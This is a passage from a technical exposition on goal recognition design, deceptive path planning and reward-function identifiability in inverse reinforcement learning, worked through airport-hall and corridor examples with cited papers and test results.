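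The guarantee weakens when the observer misses actions. The observer adds up the lowest costs of the actions that could have produced the record, and can be sure of the goal once that sum exceeds WCD. In the truck example, the observer sees at most three drives, far below 8. The third drive reveals the goal, but the observer has to work that out from the record because the guarantee never applies.

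Keren and colleagues again use two imaginary agents to compute WCD in these settings. Each must announce the signal that its action sends to the observer, and one of them gets a discount for as long as the two announce the same signals or its own actions go unseen. Only one agent gets the discount because, as in the lopsided hall, one may be able to hide for longer than the other.

### Actions that can fail

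A robot's wheels may slip when it tries to move, leaving it where it is. This could in principle keep happening for ever, so the maximum number of actions the robot might take before revealing its goal is infinite. Wayllace and colleagues therefore use the expected number.

An agent whose steps may fail needs a policy, since it can't know in advance which situations it will meet. Wayllace and colleagues look for the part of a policy that is optimal for two goals at once. This shared part covers some of the states the agent may reach and ends at what they call boundary states. They calculate the expected cost of reaching a boundary state for each shared part and define WCD as the highest of these costs. If a robot replaces the passenger in the hall and each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8, a step takes 1.25 attempts on average. Four steps up take an average of 4 × 1.25 = 5 attempts,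 so WCD is 5.

A year later, three of the same researchers, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, found that this definition could give too low a value. Their paper, *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, describes an agent with three possible goals, A, B and C. Its first action takes it to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, the best next action is the same for B and C but different for A. In the other, it is the same for A and C but different for B. An agent with goal C can therefore take two actions before it reveals its goal, wherever the first one leads.

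The original definition compares only two goals at a time. Goals A and C remain ambiguous for one action in one state and two in the other, an average of 1.5. The average is also 1.5 for B and C, and it is 1 for A and B, so the highest value is 1.5. However, an agent with goal C can always hide it for two actions, because its behaviour can match that of an agent with goal B in one state and goal A in the other.

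The revised measure, all-goals WCD, keeps track of every goal that is still possible. Wayllace and colleagues attach the list of remaining goals to each state, because the agent may reach the same state by different routes that rule out different goals. They then find the highest expected cost before fewer than two goals remain, which is 2 in their example. The revised value is never lower than the original one, and with only two goals they are equal.

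### Agents that hide their goal on purpose

The calculations so far ignore why an agent takes a particular path. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) includes agents that deviate from the best plan, whether intentionally or naively. A passenger who steps right and back to confuse the observer takes the same path as one who does so to pick up a dropped glove. The same WCD applies to both, because it is a maximum over every plan within the budget, including any that a passenger might choose in order to deceive.

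This protection depends on the budget. Every two steps added to the budget raise the hall's WCD by two. Without a limit, a passenger could pace up and down forever without getting any closer to a gate, and WCD would be infinite.

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, measure deception without a budget. In their example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations, while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one. They distinguish two ways to mislead the enemy. The convoy can hide the real destination by making another look at least as likely, or it can go further and make a false destination look more likely than the real one.

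Their observer assigns probabilities much as Ramírez and Geffner's does, but looks only at the agent's current position. For each goal, it subtracts the original distance from the remaining distance, and the goal with the lowest result is the most likely. Both gates are six steps from the entrance, so the observer rates the nearer gate as more likely, and rates the two equally when the agent is on the centre line.

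The last deceptive point of a route is the last place where the real goal is not the single most likely one. To compare routes of different lengths, Masters and Sardina measure the agent's progress at that point as the shortest distance from the start to the goal minus the shortest distance that remains. For a passenger bound for Gate 2, the closest deceptive square to the gate is the top of the centre line, two steps away. The passenger can therefore make at most 6 − 2 = 4 steps of progress while the observer is still deceived.

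A passenger can achieve this by walking straight up, or by stepping left, walking up four steps and then crossing to the right. The second route takes eight steps, and for the first five the observer believes the passenger is heading for Gate 1. The last deceptive point is the same square on both routes. Pacing up and down for an hour would deceive the observer for longer, but the passenger would be no closer to Gate 2 when the deception ended.

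The limit of four applies to an observer who doesn't suspect deception. WCD concerns only what the budget rules out, so it doesn't depend on what the observer finds likely, but the observer has to know the budget. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, a later paper by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extends deception from routes to planning problems in general, using landmarks among other tools.

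### What the worst case leaves out

An observer who wants to help an agent may need to know its plan as well as its goal. In *Plan Recognition Design*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) give the example of a footballer who sees that a teammate is going to attack but also needs to know from which side and whether a pass is coming. They define worst case plan distinctiveness as the longest sequence of actions after which two complete plans are still possible. It can't be lower than worst case distinctiveness (WCD), the equivalent measure for goals, because plans for different goals are always different plans.

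The maximum number of steps an agent can take before its route is clear can be much higher than WCD, the maximum before its goal is clear. If Gate 1 stood beside the entrance on the left, a passenger's first step would show which gate they were heading for, and WCD would be 0. But two routes to Gate 2 could still coincide for four steps, until one turned right and the other went up. In two of the three sets of problems that Mirsky and colleagues tested, the two measures were always equal, so reducing one would often have reduced the other.

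WCD also doesn't measure how long agents usually stay unrecognised. If passengers bound for Gate 2 choose among the fifteen shortest routes at random, they take only 1.33 steps on average before the step that reveals their gate. This average depends on people's habits as well as on the hall. If everyone prefers to walk straight ahead and turn at the end, it rises to 4, while WCD stays the same.

Some goals are also more common than others, so Wayllace and colleagues propose expected-case distinctiveness, which weights the path to each goal by the probability that the agent has that goal. Suppose an airport has two gates at the end of a shared corridor 20 steps long, and two more on opposite sides of the entrance. WCD is 20, but if only one passenger in a hundred uses the corridor, a passenger's goal stays ambiguous for an average of 0.2 steps.

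Wayllace and colleagues wanted to measure the average because it is sometimes impossible to shorten the longest ambiguous path, even when others that agents take more often can be shortened. Shortening those lowers the average but leaves WCD unchanged.

An average is a poor guide, however, if the agent wants to stay hidden, because such an agent won't choose its route at random.

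## Can a setting be changed so that goals show earlier?

In the airport hall, a passenger can walk straight up for four steps before an observer knows which gate they are heading for. One barrier directly in front of the entrance would force every passenger to step left or right first. A passenger who takes a shortest route would then reveal their gate immediately, and WCD would fall from 4 to 0. Nobody would have to walk further, because a passenger bound for Gate 2 needs two steps to the right anyway and can take one of them first.

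Keren and colleagues introduced this kind of redesign in 2014, together with WCD. They look for a set of actions to ban, written A¬, that solves

minimise (WCD, |A¬|), subject to C*(G) staying the same for every candidate goal G

Here C*(G) is the cost of an optimal plan for G, and |A¬| is the number of banned actions. The designer lowers WCD first and uses the number of bans only to choose between sets that achieve the same WCD. In their 2019 paper, Keren and colleagues add a limit on the number of changes and also let the designer improve the sensors or attach a condition to an action instead of banning it. For example, the managers could make passengers for Gate 1 collect a key from the bottom left corner of the hall. Those passengers would have to start by walking left, which no efficient passenger bound for Gate 2 does, so WCD would again be 0.

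The single barrier stops working if passengers may waste two steps. They can step right, go up one square, step back to the centre line and walk up three more, so WCD stays at 6, as in the open hall. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers reduce WCD to 0. This can't be right under their own definition if passengers can turn round, because a passenger could step away from the entrance and back, then still reach either gate in six more steps. WCD is therefore at least 2 wherever the barriers stand. By the same argument, if agents can undo a step and the goals stay equally close, no redesign can reduce WCD below the number of steps agents may waste, rounded down to an even number.

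The barrier also helps less if the observer can't see every square. In one version of the hall, a passenger's first step to the right leaves no record, so WCD is 1 even with the barrier in place. A sensor to the right of the entrance reduces it to 0.

Some settings need both kinds of change. In the blocks example where the observer can only hear the robot's gripper, WCD is 3. A sensor on one of the blocks reduces it to 1. If the designer also restricts the gripper so that it can only open wider, the robot has to lift that block first to achieve one of the two goals, and WCD falls to 0. The designer couldn't ban the robot from moving a block, because the robot would then be unable to achieve both goals.

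### Searching for the best changes

The simplest search starts with the unchanged setting, then tries each change on its own, then each pair of changes, and so on. For each set, it recalculates WCD and the cost of reaching each goal, and drops the set if any of these costs has risen. It stops when WCD reaches 0 or no sets are left. Because it tries smaller sets first, it finds the lowest WCD with the fewest changes.

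This soon becomes unmanageable. The hall has 5 by 5 squares and 80 possible moves between them, so there are about 1.6 million ways to ban four moves.

Keren and colleagues shorten the search by using two plans that the program finds when it calculates WCD. The plans are for different goals and share the longest ambiguous beginning. A ban that affects neither plan leaves both available, so WCD can't fall. The program therefore tries only bans on actions in those two plans. In the hall, both plans start with four steps up, and then one turns left and the other right. They contain eight different moves, so the program tries eight single bans instead of 80, including a ban on the step up from the entrance.

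A shortcut like this is safe if it never makes the program miss the best solution. Keren and colleagues prove that theirs is safe under three conditions:

- The changes don't interfere with each other, so their order makes no difference and none of them depends on another.
- If a set of changes breaks the rules, adding more changes can't repair it, and if a set is permitted, it is permitted in any order.
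- No change creates a new ambiguous path.

Bans, extra conditions on actions and better sensors meet all three requirements, as long as the designer stays within the budget and no goal becomes harder to reach.

A rule that lengthens the shortest routes can violate the third condition. Suppose the managers make everyone pass through the square to the right of the entrance. Passengers bound for Gate 1 now need eight steps instead of six. Their shortest routes can start with one step right and four up, as can those to Gate 2, so WCD rises from 4 to 5. Opening a new door could also create ambiguous paths, so the proof doesn't cover it.

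### How much redesign achieved in tests

In the 2014 tests, Keren and colleagues gave each search half an hour. The exhaustive search finished 9 per cent of the grid navigation problems, and the shortened search finished 95 per cent. For the block-stacking problems, the figures were 11 and 63 per cent. In one problem on a second type of grid, banning a single move reduced WCD from 4 to 0.

The shortened search did not lower WCD in most problems. It succeeded in 21 per cent of the grid navigation problems, 47 per cent of those on the second type of grid, 14 per cent of the delivery problems and 9 per cent of the block problems. Where it succeeded, it lowered WCD by an average of about 3.4 steps in the first three groups and one step in the last. At least 74 per cent of the grid navigation searches finished without finding any improvement, so lack of time was not the main obstacle there.

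In 2019, Keren and colleagues tested eight kinds of problem with optimal agents and up to four changes to the setting. The table shows five of the eight kinds, first with an observer who sees every action and then with one who misses some.

| Problem | WCD before, all seen | Average reduction | Share improved | WCD before, some unseen | Average reduction | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
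| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 1.29 | 82% | 13.9 | 1.37 | 84% |
| Second type of grid | 9.5 | 0.57 | 50% | 9.6 | 1.1 | 81% |
| Student on a campus | 1.2 | 1.01 | 50% | 2.3 | 0.92 | 79% |
| Computer intrusion | 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 3.5 | 1.73 | 71% |
| Space station maintenance | 42.0 | 0 | 0% | 45.7 | 1.5 | 17% |

The figures for the other three kinds are inconsistent. For deliveries, for example, the paper gives an average WCD of 0 when the observer sees everything, yet reports a reduction in more than half of the problems.

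A much larger share of the grid navigation problems improved than in 2014. One likely reason is that each problem now had only two goals, so the designer had only one pair to separate. But the reductions were small compared with the original WCD, and an agent on the grid could typically still take about nine steps before revealing its goal. In the intrusion and space station problems, all the improvement came from adding sensors, and none from bans or conditions.

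The shortcut again saved a lot of work, doubling the number of space station problems the program could finish from 60 to 120 when all actions were visible. Noisy sensors remained a difficulty, because the program has to recalculate WCD for every set of changes. For block problems with noisy sensors, each calculation took 160 seconds on average, so the program can do about eleven in half an hour.

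### When no permitted change helps

In the straight corridor with goals three and five steps from the entrance, WCD is 3. No barrier can reduce it, because a barrier in the first three steps would cut off both goals and one further along would cut off the farther goal.

The same holds wherever every optimal plan for a far goal begins with an optimal plan for a nearer one. A permitted redesign has to leave at least one optimal plan for the far goal, and that plan will still begin with an optimal plan for the nearer one, so WCD can't fall below the cost of reaching the nearer goal. Better sensors don't help either, since the problem remains even if the observer sees everything.

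The designer would have to add something to the setting. If the managers built a second passage, five steps long, to the farther goal and closed the corridor just beyond the nearer goal, the first step would show which goal a passenger was heading for.

Even a new passage would not distinguish a traveller going to Gate 2 for a flight from a visitor going there to see a friend. They want to reach the same place, so any change to the floor plan affects them equally. A designer could use incentives instead. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025), the designer changes what agents gain from their actions so that different types of agent behave differently. For example, the airport could offer a free upgrade at a desk on the left, which would attract the traveller but not the visitor.

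### Designs that hide goals

A designer may also want to protect the people in the hall by hiding their goals from observers. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) treats hiding and revealing goals as versions of the same problem. The program it describes can redesign a setting for either purpose, or for others such as keeping agents close to certain places. For example, an airport operator could use it to send passengers past the shops.

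To hide goals, the program maximises the number of steps every agent can take before an observer could know its goal. In the open hall this number is 0, because a passenger may turn on the first step. WCD is already 4, but it measures the longest a passenger can stay ambiguous, and Pozanco and colleagues want to raise the shortest. They do this with four bans, for instance by banning the step up into the top row everywhere except on the centre line. All shortest routes then go straight up for four steps, and no passenger reveals their gate during those steps.

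The program first lists the optimal plans for each goal. It can then calculate WCD by comparing how the plans begin. To reveal or hide goals, it considers banning only actions that appear in those plans. On problems where both this program and the 2014 method could lower WCD, the program was roughly 40 to 110 times faster. On the second type of grid, it took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 119.9 for the 2014 method.

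Given 15 minutes per problem, it still improved only about 16 per cent of the problems in which the aim was to reveal or hide goals or plans, and it couldn't lower WCD in any of the delivery problems. The list of plans can get very long. The hall has only 30 shortest routes, but there are 184,756 to a single goal ten squares up and ten across. Pozanco and colleagues stopped listing at 1,000 plans. With an incomplete list, the program may miss an ambiguous path and report a WCD that is too low.

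### Designing for real people

People don't always take the shortest route, and a fixed allowance for wasted steps doesn't capture which detours they tend to take. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, replace the allowance with a model of how the agent behaves, which can be a neural network trained on records of real people's behaviour. A revised version, *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025.

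They train a second network on simulated examples (150,000 random grids in one case) to predict WCD from the layout of a setting. A program then uses this network to estimate which change would lower WCD most, makes it, and repeats. Each change carries a penalty, which limits how many are made. On grids of 13 by 13 squares, neither the exhaustive search nor the shortened one could redesign a single grid within an hour. The new method handled these grids and lowered WCD more than programs that picked whichever single change looked best at each step.

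Kasumba and colleagues use "WCD" for a weaker measure than the original. Their model of the agent predicts one path to each goal, and they count the steps those paths share. If the model predicts that passengers always turn towards their gate immediately, their WCD for the open hall is 0 even without a barrier. But a passenger who walks straight up instead can still hide their gate for four steps.

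To build the model, Kasumba and colleagues paid 200 people to play navigation games on 6-by-6 grids. In the test data, the trained network predicted 84 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 71 per cent when they assumed that people take the shortest path. They conclude that people depart significantly from optimal behaviour. The 71 per cent figure alone doesn't show this, because where several routes are equally short, a prediction based on one of them can be wrong about someone who takes another.

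In a second study, another 200 people walked through 30 grids. Each person saw either the original grids or versions redesigned by one of three methods, with up to 20 changes per grid. Kasumba and colleagues then counted how many actions overlapped between people heading for different goals. The overlap was generally smallest in the grids designed with the model of human behaviour. A program that inferred goals from the first part of each walk also did best in those grids, but it used the same model, which may have given them an advantage. The overlap count is better evidence because it depends only on what people did.

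### Changing the setting during the walk

All these designers finish changing the setting before the agent arrives. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren) lets the observer intervene while the agent is acting. In the hall, a guard could let a passenger walk one step straight up, then close the way ahead. The passenger would have to turn on the next step, and passengers who turn on their first step would never meet a barrier.

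An observer who can't move barriers may still be able to choose where to look. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives an example with two possible goals and a single monitor, which the observer can place anywhere. Detecting the agent at the monitor suggests one goal, and not detecting it there suggests the other. With the barrier in front of the hall's entrance, one monitor on the square to the right would identify the gate of every efficient passenger, provided the observer knew when each passenger had come in.

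### What redesign costs the people observed

Keren and colleagues protect "user comfort" by keeping the shortest route to each goal as short as before, but passengers can still lose much of their choice of route. The open hall offers fifteen shortest routes to each gate, and the barrier in front of the entrance leaves five. The key in the corner leaves passengers bound for Gate 1 with a single route, while those bound for Gate 2 keep all fifteen. The design that hides goals leaves one route to each gate, so this kind of privacy also limits passengers' freedom of movement. Pozanco and colleagues require only that every goal stays reachable, which would allow a design that sends some passengers on a long detour.

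Redesign also makes it harder for passengers to hide their goals. With the barrier in place, they have to walk two extra steps to conceal their gate, whereas in the open hall they need no extra steps. An observer who assumes that everyone takes the shortest route will then name a gate after the first step, and may be wrong about the passengers who have something to hide. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, therefore treat redesign as a game against agents who act strategically.

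Whether the loss of privacy is worth it depends on what the observer does with the information. Keren and colleagues give the example of a home for someone with a disability, where moving the furniture could help a monitoring system notice earlier that the person is approaching a hot oven. Kasumba and colleagues warn that more accurate models of people could also be used for unethical surveillance. People who want to hide their goals can use some of the same tools, since the calculation that finds a hall's WCD also finds a route that keeps a passenger's destination ambiguous for as long as possible.

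## Can a reward function be recovered when there is no list of goals?

An observer who leaves the café off the list of candidate goals will never infer that a passenger is looking for it. One solution is to drop the list and consider every possible reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by starting with the agent's policy and searching for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

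Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions that machines could use to learn tasks. Copying the passenger's policy would be simpler, but a policy for today's hall may be useless once the airport rebuilds it. An observer who knew the passenger's reward function could still work out the best routes through the new hall.

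Even in the simplest version of the problem, the observer can't recover the reward function. In this version, the observer knows what every action does, how strongly the agent discounts the future and what the agent does in every state, and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal.

### Why a reward of zero always fits

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P(π) be the table of probabilities with which the agent's policy π takes it from each state to each other state, and let P(a) be the same table for an agent that always takes action a. Ng and Russell proved that π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

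(P(π) − P(a)) (I − γP(π))⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP(π))⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The formula compares where the agent's own choice leads with where action a would lead. The policy is optimal if no action ever leads to a better state than the agent's own choice does.

If every reward is zero, every total is zero too. Both sides of the inequality are then equal, whatever the policy. A passenger who wants nothing at all has no reason to avoid Gate 2, or to avoid walking in circles. A constant reward also fits every policy, as long as the agent goes on receiving it for ever. (The toll from the airport hall isn't constant in this sense, because it stops when the passenger reaches the gate.)

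Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere, but the other rejected functions fit the behaviour just as well as the chosen one.

### How to change the rewards and keep the behaviour

Zero is an easy answer to dismiss. Other reward functions fit just as well and look like serious descriptions of what the agent wants.

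Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, and an agent can move left or right. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk. Every other move gives no reward, including moving left from A into the wall. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to move right until reaching C.

Now attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each square s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent collects the discounted potential of the square it enters and pays back the potential of the square it leaves. With a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, the rewards become:

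| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| A into the wall | 0 | 0 |

Entering C from B now gives −4, which looks like a punishment, but it is still the agent's best choice. Turning back and then walking to C gives −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.81 × (−4) = −4.19, and pacing between B and A forever gives −5. Under the original rewards, these three choices were worth 1, 0.81 and 0. The potential has lowered each of them by exactly 5, so their order and the gaps between them are unchanged.

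C must have a potential of 0 because the walk ends there, so no later step can offset what its potential adds to or subtracts from the reward for entering. If C had a potential of −2 and the other squares had a potential of 0, the reward for entering C would be 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent would stay away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of change, known as potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies of every environment. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to do this unless one knows more about the environment. They studied rewards that designers add to speed up learning, and traced some well-known failures to bonuses that don't come from a potential. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 4.5 for each move from A to B but no penalty for leaving B. An agent at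 A can then collect a total reward of about 23.7 by moving back and forth between them forever, compared with 5.4 for finishing the walk.

The prize and the toll from the airport hall are related in the same way. Multiplying the prize by 0.9 and giving every square except the gate a potential of 10 turns the prize into the toll.

### What optimal and noisy agents reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of behaviour unchanged. Of these kinds, optimal behaviour gives the least information about the reward function. An observer who knows every optimal action in every state still learns only which actions are best, not how much better they are. In the corridor, the agent would walk to C as long as the reward for stepping back from B was below 0.19, so the observer couldn't tell a reward of 0.18 from one of −1,000.

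The general rule is that the observer can assign any value Ψ(s) to each state s, then choose any new reward function R′ for which

expected value of R′ + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Potential shaping satisfies this rule, but so do many other changes.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than an optimal agent. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage, meaning its value minus that of the best action. The agent therefore makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 10, an agent at B in the corridor enters C about 87 per cent of the time, because stepping back has an advantage of −0.19. If the reward for entering C were 2 instead of 1, the figure would be about 98 per cent. An observer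 who knows β can therefore tell the two reward functions apart, although an optimal agent would behave the same under both.

In the other model they study, the agent deliberately varies its behaviour. At each step, this "entropy-regularised" agent receives its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. It takes its own future randomness into account when it plans, whereas the agent in the first model plans as if it will make no more mistakes.

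Both kinds of noisy behaviour determine the reward function up to two changes. One is potential shaping, and the other is possible when an action has an uncertain result and the reward depends on that result. Suppose the floor at B is wet, so that a step towards C succeeds only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at B. One agent gets 1 for entering C and nothing for slipping. Another gets nothing for entering C and 4 for slipping. Both expect 0.8 from the step, so they behave identically.

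For entropy-regularised agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit. They attach the reward to the state and the action, and not to where the action leads, which removes the ambiguity about slipping. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward must then be

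f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

With these rewards, v(s) is the total the agent expects from state s, including its bonus for variety. The policy is equally consistent with every choice of v, and changing v alters the rewards only by potential shaping.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. An environment with 25 states and four actions in each has 100 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 75 independent numbers. That leaves 25 unknowns, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general environments, including those with continuous states and actions. In these environments, the reward can also change freely in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

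An observer can learn more from comparisons between walks than from the walks themselves. Skalse and colleagues imagine a judge who compares every possible pair of walks, including parts of walks and single steps, and makes more mistakes when two walks are close in value. If the observer had unlimited comparisons and knew the judge's error rate, they could recover every reward except those for impossible moves. They would learn less from a judge who never made a mistake, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one walk is than another.

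### When the ambiguity is harmless

If an engineer wants to build a robot that walks the corridor in the agent's place, any reward function that fits the agent's behaviour is good enough, because it makes the same moves optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are sufficient for this purpose, as long as the environment stays the same.

When the environment changes, potential shaping is still harmless if the discount factor stays the same, but the other changes to the reward function may not be. For example, if someone closes C, an agent that gets a reward of 0.18 for stepping back from B will move back and forth to keep collecting it, while an agent that loses 1,000 for stepping back will never do so.

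The wet floor is a more extreme case. If entering C gives a reward of x, the behaviour on the wet floor fits as long as slipping gives a reward of 4 − 4x, so x can be any number. Once the floor is dry and nobody slips, x is the only reward for that step, and the earlier behaviour doesn't limit it. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true for every action whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one. The proof depends on rewards that vary with where an action leads, so an observer who can rule out such rewards avoids the problem.

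### Choosing one reward function by assumption

Researchers who need a single answer can add a condition that rules out all but one of the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this explicitly, with what economists call a normalisation. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods do it implicitly, by treating the agent as if it cared only about the immediate reward. Neither approach gives the observer any new information about the agent.

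A condition can also express a belief about what reward functions are usually like. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that can change over time and assumes that they rarely do. An observer of the corridor might assume instead that most rewards are zero. This would favour the original reward function, in which only one move has a nonzero reward. But a potential of 0.9 at A and 1 at B gives another simple reward function. Reaching C then has a reward of zero, stepping back from B has a reward of -0.19 and bumping into the wall has a reward of -0.09. If the agent is actually avoiding these two penalties, the observer's assumption leads to the wrong answer, and further observation in this corridor could not correct the error.

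A more powerful assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which observing one entropy-regularised agent in one environment is then enough to recover its reward function, up to an added constant. A potential can stay hidden only if it changes each state's reward by the same amount whichever action the agent takes. The reward is identified if the only potentials that do this have the same value in every state. The corridor meets this condition. From A the agent can stay or go to B, so such a potential must be equal at A and B. From B it can go to A or C, so the potential must also be equal at A and C.

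### Experiments that the observer designs

The observer may also be able to change the environment and watch the agent again. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that such experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best in any environment, which they compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. An agent that wants nothing can also imitate any other agent indefinitely. They set these cases aside and ask how quickly experiments can resolve the remaining ambiguity.

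In the first setting, the observer has complete control over what each action does. The observer sorts the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the paired state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two states it prefers. The observer can test all the pairs in a single experiment and then match the winners against each other, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. A second tournament finds the worst state.

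The observer then offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay in that state for ever, or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state for ever with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The observer raises α in the next experiment if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent refuses. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards for all these states at once.

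The number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. For 25 states and an error of 0.01, it takes 17 experiments: five to find the best state, five to find the worst and seven to measure the others.

The guarantee requires that the reward depend only on the state and stay the same throughout, that the agent behave optimally in every environment, and that the observer see its whole policy each time. Amin and Singh themselves consider complete control over the environment unrealistic, since it would mean being able to send a passenger from any square to any other.

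Amin and Singh also study an observer who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x, and some of these routes pass through another square, y. The agent may want only x, or it may also like y a little. A maze that puts x at least 11 steps away and y at most four could show which, because only an agent that values y might go there instead. Their program chooses each new maze to maximise the number of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to rule out.

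They tested the program on 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They also tried many ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze. The best still misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average.

### Why two environments can be enough

Cao and colleagues need far fewer observations because their agents are noisy. The corridor shows why a second discount factor helps. An observer cannot detect the potential of 5 at B from the behaviour of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a second, more impatient agent has the same reward function but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original rewards, it also walks to C. Under the changed rewards, entering C from B still gives a reward of −4, but pacing between B and A forever gives a discounted total of about −3.67. The impatient agent would therefore turn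 back at B, so the observer could tell from its behaviour there which reward function the two agents share.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations identify the reward function up to a constant, under these assumptions:

- Both agents have the same reward function, which depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads.
- Both are entropy-regularised and otherwise optimal, and the observer knows λ.
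- The observer knows both complete policies, both discount factors and the effects of every action in both environments.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The environments or discount factors differ enough that no potential, except one that is equal everywhere, could stay hidden in both.

The first assumption matters because, if the reward could depend on where an action leads, potential shaping would preserve the behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor. Changing the effects of the actions could then never reveal the shaping. The second assumption is needed to fix the scale of the rewards, because doubling λ and every reward would leave both policies unchanged.

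Cao and colleagues stated the last assumption in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a calculation. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁P₁(a) and I − γ₂P₂(a) side by side, where the numbers 1 and 2 refer to the two environments. Then stack the results for all the actions. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

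rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations that the two policies provide. The unknowns are the values of every state in the two environments, 2|S| in all, and one of them always stays open because adding a constant to the rewards changes nothing.

If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The observer picks one action, subtracts the table for each other action from that action's table, and stacks the results. The stacked table must have rank |S| − 1. In the corridor, moving right instead of left changes the outcome at A and changes it differently at B, so the rank is 2, which is the rank required for three squares.

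Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed the test. So did two versions of a 100-square grid in which the agent's moves went wrong at different rates. But passing is not always enough in practice, because small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the recovered rewards if the two environments barely differ, as Cao and colleagues point out.

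A deadline can replace the second environment. An agent with one step left considers only the immediate reward and the final reward, while an agent with more time also considers what comes in between. By comparing its choices at different times, the observer can separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove this for rewards that don't change over time and a final reward that the observer knows. In the airport hall, if the passenger were entropy-regularised and could stand still at the entrance, the observer would need a deadline of only seven steps, because every square is within six steps of the entrance. The observer would have to watch a great many of these short walks to learn the policy.

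### What no number of environments reveals

Some parts of a reward function never affect behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather or the stock market, observing agents in different environments can't identify the reward function, however many agents are observed. For example, a passenger may love rainy days or hate them, but can't make it rain, so the same route is best either way.

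This gap is harmless for predicting routes. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward function that fits the behaviour observed in two environments will produce optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an agent in the third would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. In one example, on a grid with changing wind, the reward function could not be identified from four agents that each faced different odds for the wind's direction. But a program that used one of the reward functions that fit the agents' behaviour still found the optimal policy under odds that none of the four had faced.

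They found something similar in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the reward functions that fit the firm's behaviour still gave the right decisions when productivity became much more volatile. The observer could recover the reward function's weights exactly by assuming in advance that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment.

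*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly settles for a weaker result when agents respond to each other. Observing a single pair of policies may not identify the responding player's reward function, so the paper looks for a reward function that approximately preserves that player's best responses.

### When the observer doesn't know how patient the agents are

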